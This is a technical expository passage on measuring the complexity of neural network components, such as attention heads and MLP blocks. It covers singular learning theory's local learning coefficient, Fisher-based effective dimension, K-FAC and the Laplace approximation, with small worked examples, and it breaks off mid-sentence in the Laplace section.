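# Can Complexity Estimators Tell Specialised Network Components from General-Purpose Ones?

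## Components, degenerate minima and the meaning of complexity

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. A complexity estimator assigns a number to the trained network, or to one part of it, meant to express how complicated the learned solution is. Counting the weights, the obvious measure, works badly for neural networks. Engineers can often delete a large share of the weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate the large one, and lose little performance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, cite such results as evidence that the weight count is a poor guide to how much information a network has captured. The estimators compared here instead measure how far the weights can move from their trained values before the fit gets worse.

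Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their outputs, would like to use complexity estimates on parts of networks. A large language model has many parts, and working out by hand what each one does is slow. A score that identified the parts with one narrow job would save much of that work, and a change in the score during training might reveal a new capability forming. Whether any score can do this depends a good deal on what "complex" and "specialised" mean, and researchers do not use these words consistently.

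### Heads and blocks as sets of weights

The language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and usually one MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their results to each token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

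Because the components' outputs are added together, they can be written as separate terms. A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, where each term is one head's result multiplied by that head's slice of the layer's output matrix. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) switches heads off by multiplying their terms by zero, which removes their direct contribution without changing any stored weights. The same method works on an MLP block.

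A head therefore consists of the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, the value matrix, which determines what it copies, and its slice of the output matrix. A component is any named subset of the weights, such as a head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, write the full weight space as a product U × V, with the component's weights in V and all the others in U. V could also hold two heads or a whole layer. The usual split follows the architecture as engineers designed it, but training may well spread one job over several heads.

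### What "specialised" means

The loss is the average penalty for a network's predictions. For a language model, it is the average negative log probability the model gave to the token that came next. A component is specialised when its effect on the loss falls mostly on a narrow class of inputs, and general-purpose when the effect spreads over many classes. The standard way to observe this effect is ablation, in which researchers remove or replace the component's output and record how much worse the predictions get and on which inputs.

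*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports a clear case of specialised attention heads. The researchers trained a network to continue the output of several kinds of pseudorandom number generator, then silenced its heads one at a time. In the last layer, silencing head 0 or head 6 substantially cut accuracy on truncated linear congruential generators but barely affected accuracy on XSLRR, a permuted generator. Silencing head 3 or head 5 had the reverse effect.

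General-purpose components are harder to demonstrate, because someone has to check many classes of input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three candidates in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. They are attention heads that belong to the circuits of all six tasks in the study, where a circuit is the set of components that matter most for a task. One of them is what researchers call an attention sink, giving 76% of its attention from the final position to the marker that opens the text. Another attends to the answer labels in three of the tasks more than roughly 90% of heads do. So at least some of the six tasks share a question format, and a head that matters for all six could still be specialised to that format.

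The choice of input classes matters just as much for an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. The head's effect is spread across news and code when text is classified by subject, but nearly all of it falls in one class when individual tokens are classified by whether they continue a repetition. A claim that a component is specialised is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classes.

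A component can be simple, in the sense that a short algorithm describes what it does, without being specialised, although the two properties are easy to confuse. The induction head follows a one-line rule and works on almost every kind of text. In the two-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues studied, another head matches closing brackets and quotation marks to opening ones. Its rule is also short, but it matters only where something needs closing. The same network has multigram heads, which mainly memorise common token sequences, contiguous or with gaps. Describing these heads takes a long list rather than a short rule; one of them deals with prices, hyphenated phrases and expressions like "[number] years ago".

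"Specialised" can also be confused with "differentiated", meaning unlike the other components. Some theoretical work uses "specialised" in roughly this sense. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a small attention layer whose only task is to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. In this account, the heads start to specialise when two of them come to differ in how they align with the hidden signal, by an amount that does not vanish in the limit of large dimension. In that model the heads diverge and divide the labour at the same time, so this use of the word causes no confusion.

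Showing that two attention heads differ does not show that either has a distinct role. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the same task with varying amounts of training data. The informative token carries a constant signal plus another whose sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. With enough data, each of the two heads adapts to one sign. With less data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the analysis predicts an intermediate phase in which the heads have different weights but align with the hidden signals to exactly the same degree. They differ only in how they fit chance features of the training sample. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, and nobody has proved the method's key assumption for this setting, though simulations with 6,000-dimensional tokens agreed with the predictions.

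### Curvature, and why networks lack it

L(w) is the expected loss at weights w, L_n(w) is the average loss on n training examples, and w* is a minimum of L. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, L(w) equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence K(w) plus a constant. K(w) measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true one.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the Hessian describes to leading order how the loss rises nearby. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction, and a direction with zero curvature is called degenerate.

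The Fisher matrix is the expected outer product of gradients of the log-likelihood, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Its eigenvalues measure how fast the predicted distribution changes as the weights move. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, average over the true labels instead. The two versions can differ, but where the model matches the truth they agree and both equal the Hessian of K.

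A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has only positive eigenvalues everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. Models are usually singular because many settings of the weights compute the same function. When those settings form a continuous family, moving along the family does not change the predictions, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

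Neural networks have many such families. If every weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the unit is dead, and the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the network's output. The common ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights and bias that feed it and halving the weights that leave it also changes nothing. Murfet and colleagues use this rescaling symmetry to prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at any setting where some hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias, and that the Hessian of K is degenerate at every such setting that reproduces the truth.

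The problem remains when we study a single component. An attention head is singular even with every other weight in the network frozen, because its scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Multiplying one of these matrices by an invertible matrix and compensating in the other therefore leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

### The volume law

At a degenerate minimum, volume replaces curvature as the measure of complexity. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. In a regular model with d weights, this region is approximately an ellipsoid whose radii scale with √ε, so V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2), where c is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian's determinant. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this formula fails at a degenerate minimum. The determinant is zero there,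 so the formula divides by zero, and the second-order expansion behind it no longer determines how the volume shrinks.

The law that covers both cases comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The integer m is its multiplicity, which is often 1. At a regular minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1. In singular models, λ can be far smaller if the model can express the truth, and it never exceeds d/2. A small λ means that the acceptable region shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. The review in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as more of the nearby weight settings reaching a similarly low loss.

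Lau and colleagues interpret λ in terms of bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a point inside the smaller region takes λ more bits. A regular model with ten weights needs five more bits per halving, or half a bit for each weight, while a singular model with ten weights and λ = 2 needs two. In this sense, the LLC measures how precisely the weights must be specified to keep the solution.

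The same exponent governs Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. Take the integral of exp(−n·L_n(w)) over a neighbourhood of w*, weighted by a prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Settings whose excess loss is well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral behaves like exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times V(1/n), which shrinks as n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

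free energy ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n,

with a smaller correction of −(m−1)·log log n. Put λ = d/2 and the result is the Bayesian information criterion, the textbook penalty for extra parameters. The formula describes a trade. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example but an LLC higher by 10. The simpler, worse-fitting solution holds more probability until n reaches about 9,000, and after that the better fit wins. This is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for ordinary gradient-based training, but nobody has proved it.

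Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a ReLU network with five hidden units and 21 weights. A regular model of that size would have λ = d/2 = 10.5, and if rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, λ would be 8 with all five units in use. Their estimate was 0.56. They take this to mean that the loss near the solutions is nothing like a bowl, even one with some flat directions. But the estimate came from a sampler, with no exact value to check it against, and such a large gap could also be sampler error. The direction of a related result is more believable. When the true function needed only three of the five units, the estimate fell to 0.53, as the theory predicts for a network with spare capacity.

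The LLC does not measure how short an algorithm is. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-weight model that computes w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table only 1/16, because w can move far from zero before w⁸ noticeably changes the output. They conjecture that this mismatch may be less severe in real networks, because their weights work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

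The value also depends on the data distribution and on which weights may vary. Wang and colleagues use both dependencies. Their weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary, and their data-refined LLC replaces the training distribution with a chosen one, such as computer code. A weight-refined LLC on the training distribution is computed from a single loss averaged over every kind of input. Averaging removes information about how a component's effect differs between kinds of input, which is needed to identify specialisation.

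### Two models with known answers

Exact values of λ are rare, which makes two very small models valuable as checks.

Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts that an observation is Gaussian with mean w² and variance 1, and the true weight is w = 0. The divergence between two unit-variance Gaussians is half the squared difference of their means, so K(w) = w⁴/2. The second derivative is 6w² and the Fisher matrix, here a single number, is 4w². Both are zero at w = 0, so counting curved directions would give zero. The weights with K below ε form the interval |w| < (2ε)^(1/4), whose length scales as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A regular model with one weight would have λ = 1/2.

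If the true weight is 0.1 instead, K is approximately quadratic near that point and λ becomes 1/2. But the barrier between 0.1 and the equivalent solution at −0.1 is only 0.00005 high. When the tolerance ε is well above that, the acceptable interval contains both solutions, and its length again scales almost as ε^(1/4). λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, but every measurement uses a nonzero tolerance, so a nearly degenerate minimum can look fully degenerate when measured.

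The other model has two weights, x and y, and the loss K = x²y². Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of the smallest two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by x and then by y, when the correct output is always zero. The loss is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so the solutions form a cross along the two axes. At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2a², so its rank is 1.

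The LLC is 1/2 at both (a, 0) and the origin. Near (a, 0) the loss is approximately a²y², a trough that curves in one direction, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Around the origin, the region x²y² < ε within the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1 has area 4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε). The leading term matches the volume law with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the extra logarithm comes from the arms of the cross. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an independent rule for computing λ for polynomials in two weights from a diagram of their exponents. For x²y² the diagram has a single corner at (2, 2), and λ is the reciprocal of that coordinate, again 1/2.

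All points on the cross compute the same function, but their curvature differs. The Hessian's rank changes at the origin, and its nonzero eigenvalue 2a² grows with distance from the origin, so a raw curvature score would depend on where along the axis training stopped. λ is constant across the cross in this example, but it can vary in others. For x²y⁴, it is 1/4 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line x = 0. In general, each curved direction contributes exactly one half to λ and the remaining directions can only add to it, so λ is at least half the Hessian's rank. If the model can express the truth, λ is also at most half the number of weights. At a degenerate minimum, λ can fall anywhere between these bounds.

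Nobody can do these calculations by hand for real networks, and researchers disagree about what to do instead. One view is that curvature is enough, because an effective dimension computed from the Fisher matrix, or a Laplace approximation (which replaces the probability distribution around the solution with a Gaussian), takes little compute and captures the directions that matter at any practical scale. Researchers in singular learning theory reply that second derivatives miss the geometry that determines λ, and that estimating λ requires sampling weights around the solution. A third view is that no such score, however accurate, can establish specialisation, because specialisation concerns inputs, and that anyone who claims it has to intervene on the component and see which predictions get worse.

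## The case for Fisher-based effective dimension

The most direct way to turn curvature into a score is to count the weight directions that the network's output is sensitive to. Effective dimension is a soft version of that count. A direction with curvature far above a chosen threshold adds about one, a direction far below it adds about zero, and a direction near it adds a fraction.

Fisher-based effective dimension has no sampler to tune, and its value is fixed once someone has chosen the inputs, the labels and the threshold, which is explicit in the formula. It also takes little compute. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) computes one version with a single forward and backward pass per block, and it ranked the blocks of networks trained with seven optimisers much as sampling did. To score one attention head or MLP block, we keep only the rows and columns of the Fisher matrix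 that belong to its weights.

The Fisher matrix also works on networks that have not finished training, which in practice is most of them. Away from a minimum, the Hessian of the training loss can have negative eigenvalues and no longer describes a basin. The Fisher matrix is instead the Hessian of the divergence between the network's current predictions and its predictions after a change in weights, which the current weights always minimise. Partly for this reason, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's.

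### Four ways to count

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) counts how many cubes of side about 1/√n it takes to cover the weight space, where n is the number of observations and the Fisher matrix defines distance. The cubes are that size because n observations can distinguish two weight settings only if they lie at least about 1/√n apart.

Suppose the d weights fill a unit box and the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues fᵢ. Direction i then needs about √(n·fᵢ/2π) cubes, and never fewer than one. A smooth stand-in for this number is √(1 + n·fᵢ/2π). Multiplying over all directions and dividing the logarithm of the total by the logarithm of the resolution √(n/2π) gives

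effective dimension = Σ log(1 + κfᵢ) / log κ, with κ = n/2π.

When the Fisher matrix varies, the calculation averages the product of square roots over the weight space before taking the logarithm. It also rescales the matrix so that its average trace is d. After rescaling, directions with eigenvalues well below 2π/n add almost nothing to the score. If the matrix is nondegenerate, the score approaches d as n grows, but slowly when the eigenvalues are very unequal.

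Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, changed κ to cn/(2π log n), where c is a constant of at most 1, to prove a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. They showed that this global version tends to the highest rank the Fisher matrix reaches anywhere in the weight space. It is useless for studying a trained component because it averages over all possible weights, so two networks with the same architecture and inputs get the same score whatever they have learned.

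Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) introduced the local version in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*. It averages only over a ball around the trained weights. They tested it on networks for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10. As they randomised more of the training labels, from 20% to 100%, the effective dimension rose along with the error gap, as one would expect if memorising noise takes more weights. Both fell as the networks grew. The result on size is weaker evidence than it looks, because they divided the effective dimension by the number of weights, and that fraction can fall while the effective dimension itself rises.

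Rescaling each component's matrix by its own trace removes information about how strongly the component affects the output. Two heads whose eigenvalues have the same proportions get the same score, even if one affects the output a thousand times more than the other.

The damped count avoids this by leaving the matrix as it is:

effective dimension = Σ fᵢ/(fᵢ + δ),

where δ is the damping. A direction with fᵢ = δ adds exactly one half. According to Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Gull first used this count in a Bayesian setting in 1989, for image reconstruction, and MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. It has a clear meaning in Bayesian linear regression with unit noise. If each weight starts with prior variance 1/δ, each term is the fraction of that variance which the data removes.

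Maddox and colleagues computed effective dimension from the Hessian eigenvalues of an image classifier at many widths. Among networks wide enough to fit the training data, the wider ones had lower effective dimension and did better on test images. Effective dimension can therefore fall as the number of weights rises, even when it isn't divided by that number.

*Fisher Width* (Vu, 2026) gives the most recent definition, which is the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. This ratio never exceeds the rank and needs no damping. The trace takes very little compute to estimate, because it equals the average squared length of the gradient. But one very large eigenvalue can make the ratio small even when many other eigenvalues are nonzero. With one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is just 2. Vu's experiments cover logistic, softmax and ridge regression,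 so it is unclear how the ratio behaves on deep networks.

### Scoring one block with K-FAC

A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, so its exact Fisher block would have as many rows. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation possible because it doesn't build that block.

In a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient of one token's log-likelihood with respect to W is the outer product of the input x and the gradient g with respect to y. The exact Fisher block averages the products of pairs of entries in this gradient. K-FAC approximates the block by treating x and g as independent, which splits the average into an input factor A, the average of xxᵀ, and an output-gradient factor G, the average of ggᵀ. Every eigenvalue of the approximate block is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of G.

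In practice, one runs the network on sample text and records the inputs to W. At each position, one samples a next token from the model's predictions, backpropagates its log-probability and records g. After averaging, one finds the eigenvalues of A and G, multiplies each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of G, and computes the damped count. The largest matrices have 4,096 rows. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, collected such factors from about 20 million tokens for MLP matrices in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights.

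Suppose a block has three inputs and two outputs, so it has six weights. Let A have eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and let G have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01.

| Product of eigenvalues | Adds at damping 0.1 | Adds at damping 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0 (two directions) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.49 | 3.90 |

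On the same spectrum, the trace ratio is 1.11 and the covering formula with κ = 1,000 gives 3.00. Saying that this block "has an effective dimension of about three" therefore means very little without the definition and setting used.

### Biases in the count

The damping can change which component looks more complex. A block with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 scores 2.73 at damping 0.1 and ranks above the invented block. If the damping is reduced to 0.001, its score rises to 3.00, but it ranks below the invented block because that block's directions with small eigenvalues now count almost fully.

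The covering formulas have the same problem, with n in place of the damping. For an MNIST network with about 100,000 weights, Abbas and colleagues report a local score of 23,474 with n set to 500,000 and 33,933 with n set to ten million. Theory does not determine which scale is right. Bushnaq and colleagues, who face the same choice for the learning coefficient, call it an open problem and suggest a tolerance close to the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

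Labels are another source of error. Many programs compute the "empirical Fisher", which uses the dataset's labels, to avoid drawing labels from the model. If a model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and its predicted mean equals every observation, every gradient is zero. The empirical Fisher is then zero too, although changing the weights would still change the predictions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information and that the conditions for it to approach the true Fisher rarely hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also finds the empirical Fisher considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a curvature matrix.

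The error can be large. When Shirodkar trained small networks on increasingly noisy targets, the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher grew to about 100 times that of the true Fisher under some optimisers. The term is also ambiguous, because Abbas and colleagues and Vu use "empirical Fisher" for an average over samples drawn from the model, which does approach the true matrix.

Even with the right labels, symmetries can give the same function different effective dimensions. Suppose the correct product xy in the two-weight linear network is now 1. With unit-variance inputs and noise, the network's Fisher matrix has eigenvalues x² + y² and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at x = y = 1 and about 100 at x = 10, y = 0.1. These settings compute the same function, but with damping 1 their effective dimensions are 0.67 and 0.99. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that effective dimension is not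 invariant to such changes and compare only models with the same parameterisation. That precaution does not fully solve the problem for attention heads, because two heads of the same shape can still end up with weights at different scales.

Scoring matrices separately introduces another error. At x = y = 1, each weight on its own has a Fisher value of 1, so the separate scores add up to 2 at very small damping. But the joint Fisher matrix has rank 1, because raising x and lowering y by the same small amount changes nothing to first order. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in an attention head. If its queries and keys have 64 dimensions, the symmetry between the query and key matrices creates 64² = 4,096 flat directions, and scoring the matrices separately discards the correlations that make them flat. For layered models, *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024)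 instead uses each layer's Fisher block to build a lower bound on its own version of effective dimension.

K-FAC's independence assumption is especially worrying here because it fails most badly for specialised components. For example, a component might have two input directions. On 10% of tokens the input lies along the first direction and the output gradient has size 1. On the other 90% the input lies along the second direction and the gradient is zero, because the component's output does not matter there. The exact Fisher eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0. K-FAC multiplies the average input factor (0.1 and 0.9) by the average gradient factor (0.1) and gets 0.01 and 0.09, which puts most of the curvature on a direction that has none. At damping 0.01 the exact score is 0.91 and the K-FAC score is 1.40. Real gradients rarely vanish completely, but the example shows how the approximation could make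 a specialised component look more complex than it is.

### Narrow uses and low curvature

The best evidence that the Fisher spectrum carries information about specialisation comes from Merullo and colleagues. They ordered directions in OLMo-2's MLP matrices by K-FAC curvature and compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated them. At the input to the layer-22 MLP, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

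This may seem to contradict earlier work, which had linked memorised examples to high curvature. Their explanation is that each memorised example has high curvature along its own direction. A direction that matters for only one example looks flat when curvature is averaged over the whole dataset, while a mechanism that many examples share keeps a moderate curvature.

They then deleted the low-curvature directions from some of the MLP matrices. The model recited much less memorised text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or at answering factual questions when given the relevant text. So the low-curvature directions seem to serve narrower purposes.

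This is encouraging for the Fisher view, but an eigenvalue alone cannot show whether a direction is specialised. A direction with curvature 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere has an average curvature of 0.1, the same as a direction with curvature 0.1 on every token. Both add the same amount to every score above, although the first is highly specialised and the second is general-purpose. Merullo and colleagues could tell what the flat directions were for only because they compared different kinds of text and deleted the directions to see which abilities got worse.

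### Scores at a degenerate minimum

Effective dimension can miss the complexity of a degenerate minimum even when it is computed from the exact Fisher matrix without approximations. The natural comparison is with 2λ, twice the learning coefficient, because a regular model with d weights has 2λ = d. Bushnaq and colleagues use 2λ, measured at a chosen tolerance on their behavioural loss, as an "effective parameter count".

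The one-weight model that predicts a mean of w² is an example of the gap. At w = 0, the target is 2λ = 1/2, but the Fisher value, 4w², is 0. The damped count is therefore 0 at any damping, and the trace ratio is undefined.

For the global version, let w range from −1 to 1. The average of 4w² over this range is 4/3, so rescaling the average trace to 1 turns the matrix into 3w². For large κ, the average of √(1 + 3κw²) is about √(3κ)/2, and the score is approximately

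1 + log(3/4)/log κ.

This tends to 1 as κ grows and is already 0.96 at κ = 1,000. Almost every weight in the range is regular, and those weights dominate the average.

The local version gives exactly the same value. In a ball of radius ε around zero, rescaling by the trace turns the matrix into 3(w/ε)², and the radius cancels out of the average. The score therefore stays near 1 however small we make the ball around the degenerate point.

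| Definition | Weights used | Six-weight block | w² model at w = 0 (2λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering, global | Whole weight space | 3.00 at κ = 1,000 | Tends to 1 |
| Covering, local | Ball around trained weights | 3.00 at κ = 1,000 | Tends to 1 |
| Damped count | Trained weights only | 2.49 or 3.90 | 0 |
| Trace ratio | Trained weights only | 1.11 | Undefined |

(The covering scores for the six-weight block treat its Fisher matrix as constant.)

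The damped count errs in a predictable direction because λ is at least r/2 at a minimum where the Hessian has rank r. The bound follows from a standard result called the splitting lemma, which provides a smooth change of coordinates that turns the nearby excess loss into

u₁² + … + uᵣ² + h(v),

where the u coordinates cover the curved directions, v covers the remaining d − r directions, and h has no second-order terms. Since we are at a minimum, h is never negative. An excess loss below ε therefore forces each uᵢ to lie between −√ε and √ε, while v can at most range over the whole neighbourhood. So the volume V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2). But V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ, up to logarithms, and this is possible only if λ ≥ r/2.

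The bound is exact when h is zero, meaning that the directions without curvature are completely flat. Otherwise it can be loose. Bushnaq and colleagues point to sets of solutions that cross, as they do when the loss is x²y², and to directions in which the loss is quartic. For example, when the loss is x² + y⁴, half the rank is 1/2 and λ is 3/4.

Each term of the damped count is less than one, so the count never exceeds the rank. Where the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, half the exact damped count is therefore never above λ. The approximations described above can make the computed count higher or lower than the exact one.

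Damping captures part of what happens near a degenerate minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c very small, which has a nearly degenerate minimum at zero. For this loss, 2λ looks like 1/2 at tolerances well above c⁴ and like 1 well below it. The curvature at zero is 2c², so the damped count also rises to 1 as the damping shrinks, but it starts from 0 instead of 1/2 because it leaves out the quartic term.

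### Recovering the order of a degenerate direction

Shirodkar argues that the Fisher matrix still contains the missing information if we evaluate it slightly away from the trained weights. Suppose moving a distance t along a degenerate direction changes the output by an amount proportional to tᵏ, where the whole number k is the direction's order. The divergence then grows as t^(2k), so the acceptable interval at tolerance ε has a length proportional to ε^(1/(2k)), and the learning coefficient along that line is 1/(2k). The output's derivative grows as t^(k−1), so the Fisher value along the direction, which is the derivative squared, grows as t^(2(k−1)). A log-log plot of the Fisher value against t is therefore a straight line with slope 2(k − 1), which gives k.

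In the w² model, the Fisher value at distance t from zero is 4t². Its slope on a log-log plot is 2, so k = 2 and 1/(2k) = 1/4, which is the λ that the pointwise count missed.

For a real network, Shirodkar first looks for a candidate direction among the smallest eigenvalues of the K-FAC factors. He then shifts the weights along it by 16 distances between 0.01 and 0.5, computes the Fisher value at each distance using labels drawn from the model, and fits the slope over the straightest stretch. This requires no further training. A direction that reflects a symmetry usually stays flat, but some symmetry directions are curved and can be mistaken for k = 2. Only their tiny Fisher values distinguish them, and in one case these were a million times smaller than those of an ordinary direction.

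The method works well where the right answer is known in advance. Shirodkar set all the weights into and out of one hidden unit to zero; the predicted order then depends on the activation function. The scan returned the predicted values of 2 for GELU, 3 for squared ReLU and 4 for cubed ReLU. In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where the order should equal the depth, it returned 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In vision transformers trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, it returned 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.0 for GELU, also as predicted.

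Each of these successes required a degenerate direction to have formed and a detector that could find it. In a deep transformer trained with the standard Muon optimiser, no direction gave a clean slope. Shirodkar expects the same result in most language models during ordinary pretraining, when the network is still adding structure rather than losing it. None of the models contained a cleanly dead attention head, so the method has not yet recovered an order for any head.

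Even a correct order describes the loss along only one line through weight space. Along the diagonal x = y = t, the loss x²y² becomes t⁴, which gives k = 2 and a coefficient of 1/4, but the λ at the origin is 1/2. To estimate λ for the whole neighbourhood, Shirodkar combines several directions, adding their coefficients when they are independent and taking the smallest when their sets of solutions cross. This gave exactly the right λ on twelve small models whose λ was known, including linear networks with one weight per layer.

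The procedure fails on wider linear networks, where each layer is a matrix and the correct output is always zero. With two 2×2 matrices, it treated all eight weights as ordinary curved directions and returned 4, when the true λ is 3/2. In a three-layer example it erred the other way, returning 1/2 instead of 2. Measuring individual orders more accurately does not help, because the solutions in these networks cross along combinations of weights that do not line up with any single coordinate. Shirodkar can recover the right values by recognising the type of network and applying the known formula for it. Where no formula is known, the paper recommends sampling to get a single overall number.

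## The case for Laplace approximations

Computing an effective dimension requires choosing a damping, and the choice can change which component looks more complex. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the weights around a trained solution, offers a way to set the damping from the training data. Its complexity score is one part of a formula for the probability of the data under the model as a whole.

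### From curvature to evidence

The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that we fix before looking at the data. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero in which every weight has variance 1/α, where α is the prior precision. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding (α/2)‖w‖² to the total loss, and training with it finds the most probable weights given the data and this prior.

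The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, taken over all weights instead of one neighbourhood. If E(w) = n·L_n(w) − log prior(w), the evidence is the integral of exp(−E(w)). At a minimum ŵ of E the slope is zero, so to second order

E(w) ≈ E(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ), with A = nH + αI,

where H is the Hessian of the average loss and I is the identity matrix. The integral is now Gaussian, which gives

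−log evidence ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) − log prior(ŵ) + ½ log det A − (d/2) log 2π.

The terms that matter are the loss at the solution, the prior at the solution and half the log-determinant of the curvature. Substituting the Gaussian prior, and writing hᵢ for the eigenvalues of H, turns this into

−log evidence ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (α/2)‖ŵ‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + n·hᵢ/α).

The last two terms are the penalty for complexity. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) explains this penalty with the "Occam factor". Suppose a model has one weight, the prior allows a range of width 10, and the data narrow it to 0.1. The evidence is then roughly the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by 0.1/10, because only a hundredth of the values the prior allowed are still plausible. In the formula above, direction i has prior width 1/√α and posterior width 1/√(n·hᵢ + α), so each term of the sum is the logarithm of the factor by which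 the data narrowed that direction. MacKay stresses that this penalty differs from algorithmic complexity. The penalty measures how precisely the weights must be set, and it depends on the amount of data.

The sum grows with log n at the rate ½ Σ n·hᵢ/(n·hᵢ + α), which is half the damped count with damping α/n. MacKay interprets the damped count as the effective number of parameters that the data determine. The true penalty instead grows with log n at the rate λ.

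We can also use the evidence to choose α. Within the approximation, the evidence is highest when α‖ŵ‖² equals the effective number of parameters. In one of MacKay's examples, a curve-fitting problem with 60 adjustable coefficients, the most probable α was 2.5, with an error range of 1.3 to 5.0, and finding it required no held-out data.

### Scoring a component

The matrix A has one row for each weight, so it is too big to build for a large network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviews the approximations that make the method practical. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. This matrix never has negative eigenvalues, and for common losses it equals the Fisher matrix.

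That matrix is just as large, so it has to be approximated further. A diagonal version keeps one curvature value per weight and ignores all correlations between weights. K-FAC keeps two smaller factors per layer. A subnetwork version applies the Gaussian to a chosen subset of the weights and freezes the rest at their trained values.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, use the K-FAC version to compute the evidence of whole networks. Because K-FAC treats layers as independent, the determinant is a product over layers and its logarithm is a sum with one term per layer. We can therefore read off a score for a single matrix:

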